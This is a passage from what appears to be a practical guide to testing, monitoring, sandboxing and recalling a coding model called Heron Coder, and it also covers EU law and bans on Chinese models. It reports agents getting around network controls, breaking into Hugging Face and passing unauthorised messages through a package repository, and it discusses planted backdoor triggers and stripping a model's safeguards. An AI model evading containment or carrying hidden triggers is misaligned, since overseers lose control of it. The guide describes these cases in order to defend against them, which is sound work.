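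Tests cover only situations someone thought to include, so the firm also needs to review what happens in production. Useful signals include changes that developers later revert, scanner findings, rejected proposals, refusals and direct complaints. Production supplies far more data than any test. If Heron Coder completes about 6,700 working changes in a five-day week and developers revert 2% of them, the firm will see about 134 reverts, typically varying by about 11 by chance. A rise to 2.5% would add about 34 reverts, about three times that variation.

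These signals are harder to interpret than test scores. Reverts may increase because of a rushed deadline, and scanner findings may increase because the scanner has new rules. A revert can also come weeks after the change. The agent should therefore attach a configuration identifier to every change it makes, and the firm should keep a dated list of configuration updates. OpenAI made its user reports much more useful by linking each one to the hardware that handled the conversation.

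For a hosted model, the log should include the model name that the service returns. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a forum user posted a log in which GPT-5.2 had answered a request for GPT-5.3-Codex. This single report is unconfirmed, but the user could make it only because the tool had recorded the model name.

### How large a drop a test can detect

Suppose Heron Coder passes 80% of the 500 tasks. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

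√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

The difference between two independent runs has a standard error √2 times that of a single run, or 2.5 points. At the usual 5% threshold, the score has to fall by about 5 points for the drop to be statistically significant. If the true drop is 3 points, the test will detect it only about one time in five.

This calculation treats the two runs as if they used different tasks. When they use the same ones, most tasks give the same result both times and reveal nothing about a change. McNemar's test therefore looks only at the tasks whose results differ. If 30 tasks newly fail and 12 newly pass, the statistic is

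(30 − 12) / √(30 + 12) = 2.78,

which gives a *p*-value near 0.006. In other words, an unchanged model would produce so lopsided a split about six times in 1,000. (An exact calculation gives 0.008.) The pass rate has fallen by 3.6 points, and a comparison of the two rates alone would give a *p*-value of about 0.17. With roughly 42 changed tasks per comparison, the paired test would detect a true drop of 3 points nearly two times in three.

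For this comparison, the regression suite should include the tasks that Heron Coder failed as well as those it passed. A package's regression suite normally contains only tests that passed under the old version. If the firm keeps only the tasks that Heron Coder passed, the model will seem to get worse even if nothing has changed, because it passed some of them by luck. In the KISS Sorcar experiment, 31 of 89 tasks had mixed results over five runs.

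### Testing every week without constant false alarms

A weekly test at the 5% level will produce an average of 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year on an unchanged model. About half of them will look like improvements. After a few fruitless investigations, the team may start to ignore the alarms.

The simple correction for multiple comparisons would require a *p*-value below about 0.001 in each of the year's 52 tests, so the firm would dismiss the split of 30 to 12. Group sequential designs, which are common in medical trials, work better when the number of tests is known in advance. They require very strong evidence in early tests and less in later ones, while keeping the total risk of a false positive at 5%. They suit the trial of an upgrade because it has a planned end.

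Open-ended monitoring needs a test that remains valid however often someone looks. One such test works like a bet. The firm starts with an imaginary $1 and multiplies it by 1.4 for every task that newly fails and by 0.6 for every task that newly passes. If the model has not changed, both results are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. The chance that a fair bet ever turns $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The firm can therefore check after every task and raise an alarm at $20, with a total false-alarm risk of no more than 5%. With 30 new failures and 12 new passes, the stake reaches

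1.4³⁰ × 0.6¹² ≈ $53.

The bet is fair only if the firm sets the multipliers in advance and reruns the reference configuration each week. If the firm compared each week's results with the same old run, any chance error in that run would affect every comparison.

After a long quiet period, the test is also slow to detect a decline, because the stake has shrunk and takes a long time to grow back. With 42 changed tasks a week and no real decline, the stake will usually be below a tenth of a cent within two weeks. The firm can top it up to $1 at the start of any week when it is lower. Doing so gives up the 5% lifetime limit on the chance of a false alarm, but if the firm raises the alarm at $104, false alarms will be at least 104 weeks apart on average.

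### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Results on some of those 42 tasks would change even with random sampling switched off, because rounding depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. If the computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums into parts that it computes in parallel, and the serving software may choose a different split when the service is busier, which changes the order of addition.

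For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times with random sampling off and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order regardless of server load, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten operations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process a batch of 1,000 requests on a smaller Qwen3 model.

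The firm could accept that slowdown on a test server. If it also fixes the sampling, an unchanged configuration should give identical answers, so a single different token shows that something has changed, as a different hash does for a file. But the token does not show whether the change is harmful, and every edit to the instructions will alter some answers. An agent's work also depends on commands whose timing and output can vary. Deterministic serving is therefore most useful for catching accidental changes to the serving stack.

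Testing one request at a time should not replace tests under normal conditions. Anthropic's compiler fault occurred only with certain numbers of simultaneous requests, so a server that always processed one request at a time could have missed it. Anthropic fixed the fault by selecting the most likely tokens exactly instead of approximately and by using higher precision in some steps. The fix slightly reduced efficiency, and it does not make every answer identical.

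### Upgrading and rolling back

When Northlake releases a new version of Heron Coder, the firm should first repeat its file and lineage checks, since the base model may have changed. It can then run both the old and new versions on the 500 tasks, and after that on a sample of current work, showing developers only the old version's output.

The firm has to decide beforehand how much worse the new version may be. "No significant difference" is a poor standard, because a small test will rarely find a significant difference even if the new version is worse. Suppose the firm will tolerate a drop of at most 3 points. If results change on 42 of 500 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points, so to pass, the new version can score at most about half a point lower than the old one.

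A higher average score can also hide a serious loss. If 40 tasks newly pass and 25 newly fail, the new version scores 3 points higher overall, but the 25 failures might mostly involve permission checks. Someone should read those failures before the upgrade. If they share a cause, the firm can keep the old version for that kind of work.

After the tests, the firm can give the new version to ten of its 200 developers for two weeks, then to everyone. The firm should be ready to restore the whole old configuration, not just the weights, because instructions written for one model may not suit another. Anthropic added its limit on message length to prepare for Opus 4.7, but the limit also lowered Opus 4.6's score.

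Rolling back does not remove the code the new version has already written. If the firm discovers after ten working days that a configuration was faulty, developers may by then have merged thousands of its changes. The firm can use the configuration identifier to find those changes and review the riskiest ones, such as those that affect logins or payments.

### Preparing for retirement

The firm can keep Heron Coder indefinitely, although new serving software may eventually stop supporting it. The provider of a hosted model, however, can retire an old version on a fixed date, and customers then have to move even if the replacement fails their tests.

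The customer should record every retirement date and begin testing a replacement as soon as one is available. DoorDash's embedded model could take up to six months to replace, so three months' notice would be too short for a system like it unless the company had already prepared an alternative.

A team can prepare by keeping a second model, preferably from another provider, that has already passed the acceptance test. It should include this model in the six-monthly tests and occasionally use it for a day of real work to find instructions and tools that depend on the main model. The backup is also useful in an outage. When requests for GPT-5.3-Codex began failing in July 2026, GitHub (2026) advised users of its coding assistant to select another model until the upstream provider fixed the fault.

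## Deciding whether to admit the model, and responding when it fails

The firm has a lineage record, verified files, test scores and a signed statement for Heron Coder. There are also things it cannot determine, such as what the training data contained and whether its searches missed a trigger. The same evidence may justify one use of the model and not another, so the firm should decide on each use separately.

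### An evidence file with three levels

An evidence file records what a team knows about one configuration of a model, the decision, and the name of the person who made it. We compiled the levels below for this reference from the checks in earlier sections; they are not a published standard. Levels 2 and 3 each add to the requirements of the level before.

| | Level 1: autocomplete with full review | Level 2: an agent that changes code | Level 3: critical systems |
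|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage record | Name, version, supplier, license and declared base model | A test of the declared base, or a written commitment from the supplier | Every ancestor identified, and written answers about training data |
| File checks | Pinned revision, matching hashes, a format that cannot run code, a comparison of the chat template | The developer's signature; for a quantized copy, an exact rebuild or in-house conversion | Verification every time a server loads the model |
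| Checks on a hosted model | Logged version names | Comparison of outputs with a reference; notice of changes in the contract | A fixed version, with hardware reports where the host offers them |
| Tests | 100 private tasks and a scan of the results | The full acceptance test, customer comparisons and searches for triggers | Tasks from the critical system itself, and a repeat by an independent tester |
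| Retesting | 100 tasks after every change | Weekly and six-monthly tests | The full test before a change takes effect |

Level 2 requires much more than level 1 because an agent's commands take effect before anyone reads them. Level 3 is for software whose failure could injure people, stop an essential service or expose many customers' data, even if the model only suggests a line at a time.

Level 1 is appropriate only if developers actually read the suggestions. If the editor's logs show them accepting 50 lines after two seconds, the team should apply level 2.

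A missing entry should count as a failure, since otherwise the supplier that discloses least would have the fewest failures. A manager outside the team that wants the model can grant an exception, with a written reason and an end date. Small companies will need some exceptions. A team of five cannot spend $50,000 on testing one model, but it can restrict what an agent does, which costs far less.

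### The decision on Heron Coder

Suppose the firm's tests gave these invented results:

- 211 of 300 ordinary changes worked, against a pass mark of 200.
- All five runs worked on 20 of 40 issues, against a mark of 18.
- An expert found one serious flaw in 200 working changes, where the firm allows two.
- 129 of the 300 runs on past vulnerabilities were working and secure, against a mark of 120.
- The customer comparisons showed no clear gap, and the searches for triggers found nothing.

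If the lineage test also confirms Heron Base as the base model, Heron Coder qualifies for level 2. The firm can then let the agent work on ordinary repositories until the signed statement expires in May.

The agent does not qualify for level 3. The firm has only Northlake's own account of the training data, no outsider has repeated the test, and none of the 60 security tasks came from the software that opens and closes valves for the water utility. The firm should keep the agent out of that software's repository. It can still use the agent on the utility's billing pages if a fault there could not stop the water supply or expose many customers' records.

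A model that passes can still carry substantial risk. One serious flaw in 200 changes is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.35%. At that upper rate, roughly 1,333 working changes a day would include about 31 seriously flawed ones.

### Restricting what the agent can do

The firm should assume that Heron Coder will sometimes run a harmful command, whether through a mistake, a planted trigger or a malicious instruction in a file it reads. Ordinary access controls limit the damage in each case:

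- The agent runs in a disposable virtual machine that holds no production passwords or customer data.
- It can write only to a branch of the repository it is working on, using a credential that expires with the task.
- It can reach only the network addresses that the task requires.
- It cannot merge or deploy code, or edit its own instructions, the tests or the checks that guard the main branch.

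The firm has to enforce these limits outside the agent's own software. Kainan and Hershman point out in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) that rule files and tool restrictions inside a coding tool work only if the session loads them. If it does not, the tool still produces a change, and nothing in that change shows that the rules were missing.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face after getting around network controls during cybersecurity tests. An independent review found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages that the test did not allow. The agents sent them through an internal package repository. A permitted service can therefore become a way out, so the firm should log what its agents upload to each one as well as what they download.

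A badly configured check can also let unchecked changes into the main branch. On GitHub, a required check that reports "skipped" counts as satisfied. If the firm's security check skips any change for which it has no data, those changes can be merged. The check has to report a failure instead.

### What reviewers and scanners catch

Access controls do not protect against vulnerabilities in code that the firm chooses to merge. Code review and static analysis have to catch these, but there is little direct evidence of how well they do so in model-written code.

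In Hirundo's experiment, the scanner missed almost every application that attacks could break into. The experiment tested only one scanner with one set of rules, but a team should not assume that its own scanner does better until it has tested that scanner on code with known flaws.

Human reviewers also miss many vulnerabilities. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not reliably better. People wrote that application, and a model's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. The firm's check on its own reviewers is therefore better evidence for its purposes than any published figure. In that check, the reviewers read 60 of Heron Coder's changes without seeing the attack results.

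Using both reviewers and the scanner lets more flaws through than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of serious flaws and the scanner catches 20%. If they miss flaws independently, 32% get through (0.4 × 0.8), or about 10 of the 31 flawed changes a day. If the scanner catches only flaws that the reviewers also catch, 40% get through, or about 12. The second figure is probably closer, because some flaws, such as a missing permission check, are hard for both to detect.

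Reviewers' time is also limited. Reviewing 1,333 changes a day at ten minutes each takes about 222 hours, or 67 minutes for each of the 200 developers. The firm should spend more of that time on changes to logins, permissions, payments, encryption and requests to outside addresses. Before anyone merges these changes, it can require that a named security reviewer check them and that they pass a set of simulated attacks.

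The rule should select such changes by folder and also cover any change, in any folder, that adds a way to read or export stored data. A new page that lists invoices may be in an ordinary folder and still show one customer's invoices to another.

### Reporting a flaw in a model's behavior

When attackers uploaded malicious versions of litellm, the advisory had an identifier and a list of affected versions, and users could install a clean version. China's July 2026 warning about Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, took the same form because it concerned the tool's program and not the model's weights. China Economic Review's *China issues security alert over Claude Code* (2026) reports an allegation, published in a database run by the industry ministry, that the tool could send users' locations and identifiers to remote servers without consent. The Express Tribune's *China issues 'backdoor'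 security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) lists the affected versions as 2.1.91 through 2.1.196. Users could uninstall the tool or upgrade to a version without the flagged code.

Suppose instead that Heron Coder often leaves out the permission check when it adds a data export. CVE entries mainly cover the software around a model (see the first section), so this flaw in the model would probably get no identifier. If the firm sells a customer portal with a faulty export, the portal could get one, and so could every other product in which the model made the same mistake. Each entry would normally describe only that product, so the bugs would look unrelated to someone reading the catalog.

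*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes a separate system for reporting AI flaws, including unsafe behavior as well as security holes. The system would have standard reports, legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, and a shared body that passes reports to every developer whose model might have the same flaw. A shared body suits code models particularly well, because a defect in Heron Base could affect every model built on it. It would work only if the developers of those models had recorded their lineage.

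A useful notice about a behavioral flaw has to contain a measurement. For the export problem, it might state that version 1.1 omitted the check in 56 of 400 tasks, compared with 12 of 400 for version 1.0, and give the full configuration and the tasks. "Fixed in version 1.2" would then mean that the rate had fallen on those tasks, not that the flaw was gone, as it can mean for a package. The firm can write such a notice itself and send it to Northlake and to any customer that relies on the signed test results.

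### Why withdrawing the model is not enough

Withdrawing Heron Coder stops it from writing more code, but the code it has already written remains in the firm's repositories, in old release branches and in products on customers' machines. This code is harder to fix than a faulty package, which an upgrade usually replaces everywhere it runs. Scanners can't look the code up by package name, and every export may have a slightly different mistake, so no single patch will repair them all. Other agents may also imitate the code.

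To find that code, the firm needs to know which model wrote each change. Git records who committed a change, which is usually the developer who started the agent. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed record that fills the gap:

1. While the agent works, separate software saves a log of the session, with the prompts, the commands and their results. The log names the coding tool and can name both the model the tool requested and the model that answered.
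2. When the change reaches the main branch, the software signs an in-toto statement whose subject is that commit. The statement lists the hash of every session log that contributed to it, the accountable person and any reviewers.
3. A registry stores the logs and the statement. Before a merge or release, a gate verifies the signature and the hashes and blocks the change if the record is missing.
4. If someone later discredits a model, the firm searches the logs for its name, finds the statements that cite those logs and obtains a list of commits.

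Waiting for the main branch matters because developers often combine or rewrite commits before then, which changes their identifiers.

The format's model field is optional, so a valid record could name the coding tool but omit the model, and the search in the last step would miss that record. The firm should make the field mandatory and add a hash of the whole configuration, because the name "Heron Coder 30B" does not distinguish the 4-bit copy from the original or one set of instructions from another.

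A valid signature also does not prove that the record is complete, because a session can bypass the logging software and someone can delete a record. The agent must therefore have no access to the signing key or the stored logs. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software registries, and their paper describes a design without reporting its use in practice. A firm could still get much of the benefit with almost no effort by adding a configuration identifier to every commit message. It could then list the affected changes, but the identifier would not show what the agent did or prove that nobody had edited the label.

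### How much work a recall takes

Suppose the firm discovers the export problem 30 working days after it adopted version 1.1. Heron Coder has completed about 40,000 working changes in that time, and developers have merged 80% of them, or 32,000. The firm first returns to its previous approved configuration. It keeps a copy of the faulty one to reproduce the problem.

The records list all 32,000 changes, and the session logs show that 4,800 of them touched code that reads or exports stored data. The table assumes 15 minutes per change, the earlier rate of $100 an hour, and ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on the recall.

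| What the firm reviews | Changes | Hours | Cost | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything Heron Coder wrote | 32,000 | 8,000 | $800,000 | 133 |
| Changes that read or export data | 4,800 | 1,200 | $120,000 | 20 |

Without any records, the firm would also have to review the changes that people wrote, because it could not tell them apart.

Reviewers will still miss some flaws. If 2% of the 4,800 changes lack the check, 96 are flawed, and reviewers who catch 75% of them will miss 24. An automated attack that requests each export as the wrong user would catch more, and the firm can keep it as a regression test.

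The firm should also read a random sample of the other 27,200 changes in case its search was too narrow. If a sample of 300 contains no such flaw, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 270 changes. Some of the code will have moved or changed since the original commit, and the records do not track individual lines. Kainan and Hershman leave line-level tracking to future work.

### What EU law requires

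The recall may bring legal duties if the firm sells its portal in the European Union. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies to most software and connected devices on the EU market. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting in their products, including products already on sale. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. The firm would have to warn the authorities long before finishing a 20-day review.

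Most of the act's other duties apply from December 11, 2027. A company that builds a model into its product will then have to do the following:

- assess the product's security risks and release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities
- exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free and open-source ones
- keep a machine-readable bill of materials that covers at least the top-level dependencies
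- test the product regularly and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years

Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The act's duties apply to the finished product, so a maker would gain little by arguing that a file of weights is not a component. Lawyers could make that argument because the act defines software as computer code. If an attacker can prompt an embedded model to reveal another customer's records, the product has an exploitable flaw even if the flaw has no CVE number. The support period is a harder problem for a product that depends on a hosted model. The provider may retire the model long before the five years end, so the maker needs a tested replacement.

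Heron Coder differs because the firm uses it to write the portal and does not ship it, so it doesn't belong in the portal's bill of materials as a component. But the firm is as responsible for the code it generates as for code its own developers write, and an insecure export is the firm's vulnerability to report and fix.

The EU's AI Act also requires logging and human oversight for high-risk AI systems. Kainan and Hershman give the amended starting dates as December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. They add that these duties do not automatically extend to a development tool used to build another product.

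### Rules based on a model's origin

Governments have also begun to exclude models because of who made them, whatever their test results.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order against DeepSeek | Federal civilian agencies | DeepSeek's products and third-party products developed with them | In force |
| House chairmen's proposals | Federal agencies and contractors, and operators of high-risk critical infrastructure | All models developed in China | Not law |
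| China's warning about Claude Code | Nobody; it is advice to users | The listed versions of one American coding tool | Issued in July 2026 |

On October 20, 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they have, unless they obtain an exception. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the date on the signed order as July 24, but Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates it to June 26. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to request an exception. Counted from July 24, that period ended on September 22, four weeks before the order was published. The order does not apply to national security systems, and The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*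 (2026) adds that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

Most of the department's reasons concern data. DeepSeek's own service stores information in China, where the government has broad powers to obtain it. The department also warns that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Johnson observes that some of the privacy concerns could apply equally to other Chinese and American models.

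The House chairmen would go further. Bot Mutiny reports that their ban would cover every model developed in China. Federal agencies and contractors could use these models only under a limited waiver, and operators of critical infrastructure could not use them for high-risk functions. One of the chairmen, John Moolenaar, has a bill that would ban from federal systems all models from countries the US classes as foreign adversaries, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

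China's warning was formally about a tool's behavior, but the dispute soon became about the tool's origin. *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the code as an experiment to stop others from illicitly training models on Claude's outputs, and noted that its policy already barred users in China. Alibaba had told its staff the week before that it would ban the tool, according to *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). Analysts expected more Chinese developers to switch to domestic products. A company with engineers in China and the United States may soon need two approved models.

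### Bans compared with testing standards

The best argument for a ban is that testing cannot rule out a planted trigger. If an agency has good reason to think that a supplier might plant one, or might be forced to by its government, refusing the supplier's models reduces the risk without the need to find the trigger. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner also argue that waiting is expensive. They recall that American carriers bought cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment despite an official warning in 2012, and that Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace it.

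However, a ban does nothing about the insecure code that permitted models write. On the hardest security tests, more than half of their working programs are insecure. A ban may also leave a buyer with a weaker model. In the ranking the chairmen cite, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Banning legitimate users also doesn't keep the weights away from attackers. Bot Mutiny cites the report's estimate that stripping most of the safeguards from a new model by the Chinese company Zhipu cost about $4,400.

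The scope of a ban is also hard to define. Thomson Reuters runs a version of Alibaba's Qwen that it has "substantially retrained", according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). A ban on Chinese models would have to specify whether it covers retrained versions like this one, and enforcing it would depend on lineage records that many companies lack.

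A testing standard avoids that problem by holding every model to the same pass mark, and it gives suppliers a reason to improve. But developers can train models to pass a public test, and a model with a well-hidden backdoor will pass it. According to Smalley, the chairmen recommend systematic evaluation of Chinese models as well as bans.

Disclosure is a milder option. AsiaOne reports that the Trump administration has considered making American companies state publicly which Chinese models they use. Officials hope this would discourage their use without a new restriction. A disclosure rule would tell customers more if it covered every model's lineage, since buyers also need to know when a model is built on an undisclosed American one.

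A ban is easiest to justify for a hosted service that sends data to a government with the power to demand it, because no test of the code would reveal that risk. Lineage records, tests and containment address more of the likely harm when a company runs the weights on its own servers. Critical systems are a reasonable exception, because an operator that cannot test for a trigger may sensibly refuse any supplier it does not trust, wherever that supplier is.

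The DeepSeek order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That clearly includes a chatbot built on a DeepSeek model. It might also include an ordinary program that a DeepSeek model helped to write, even if the finished product contains no AI. A company that sells software to federal agencies should ask them in writing whether they interpret the order that broadly, and it will need a record of which model wrote each change to show that it complies.
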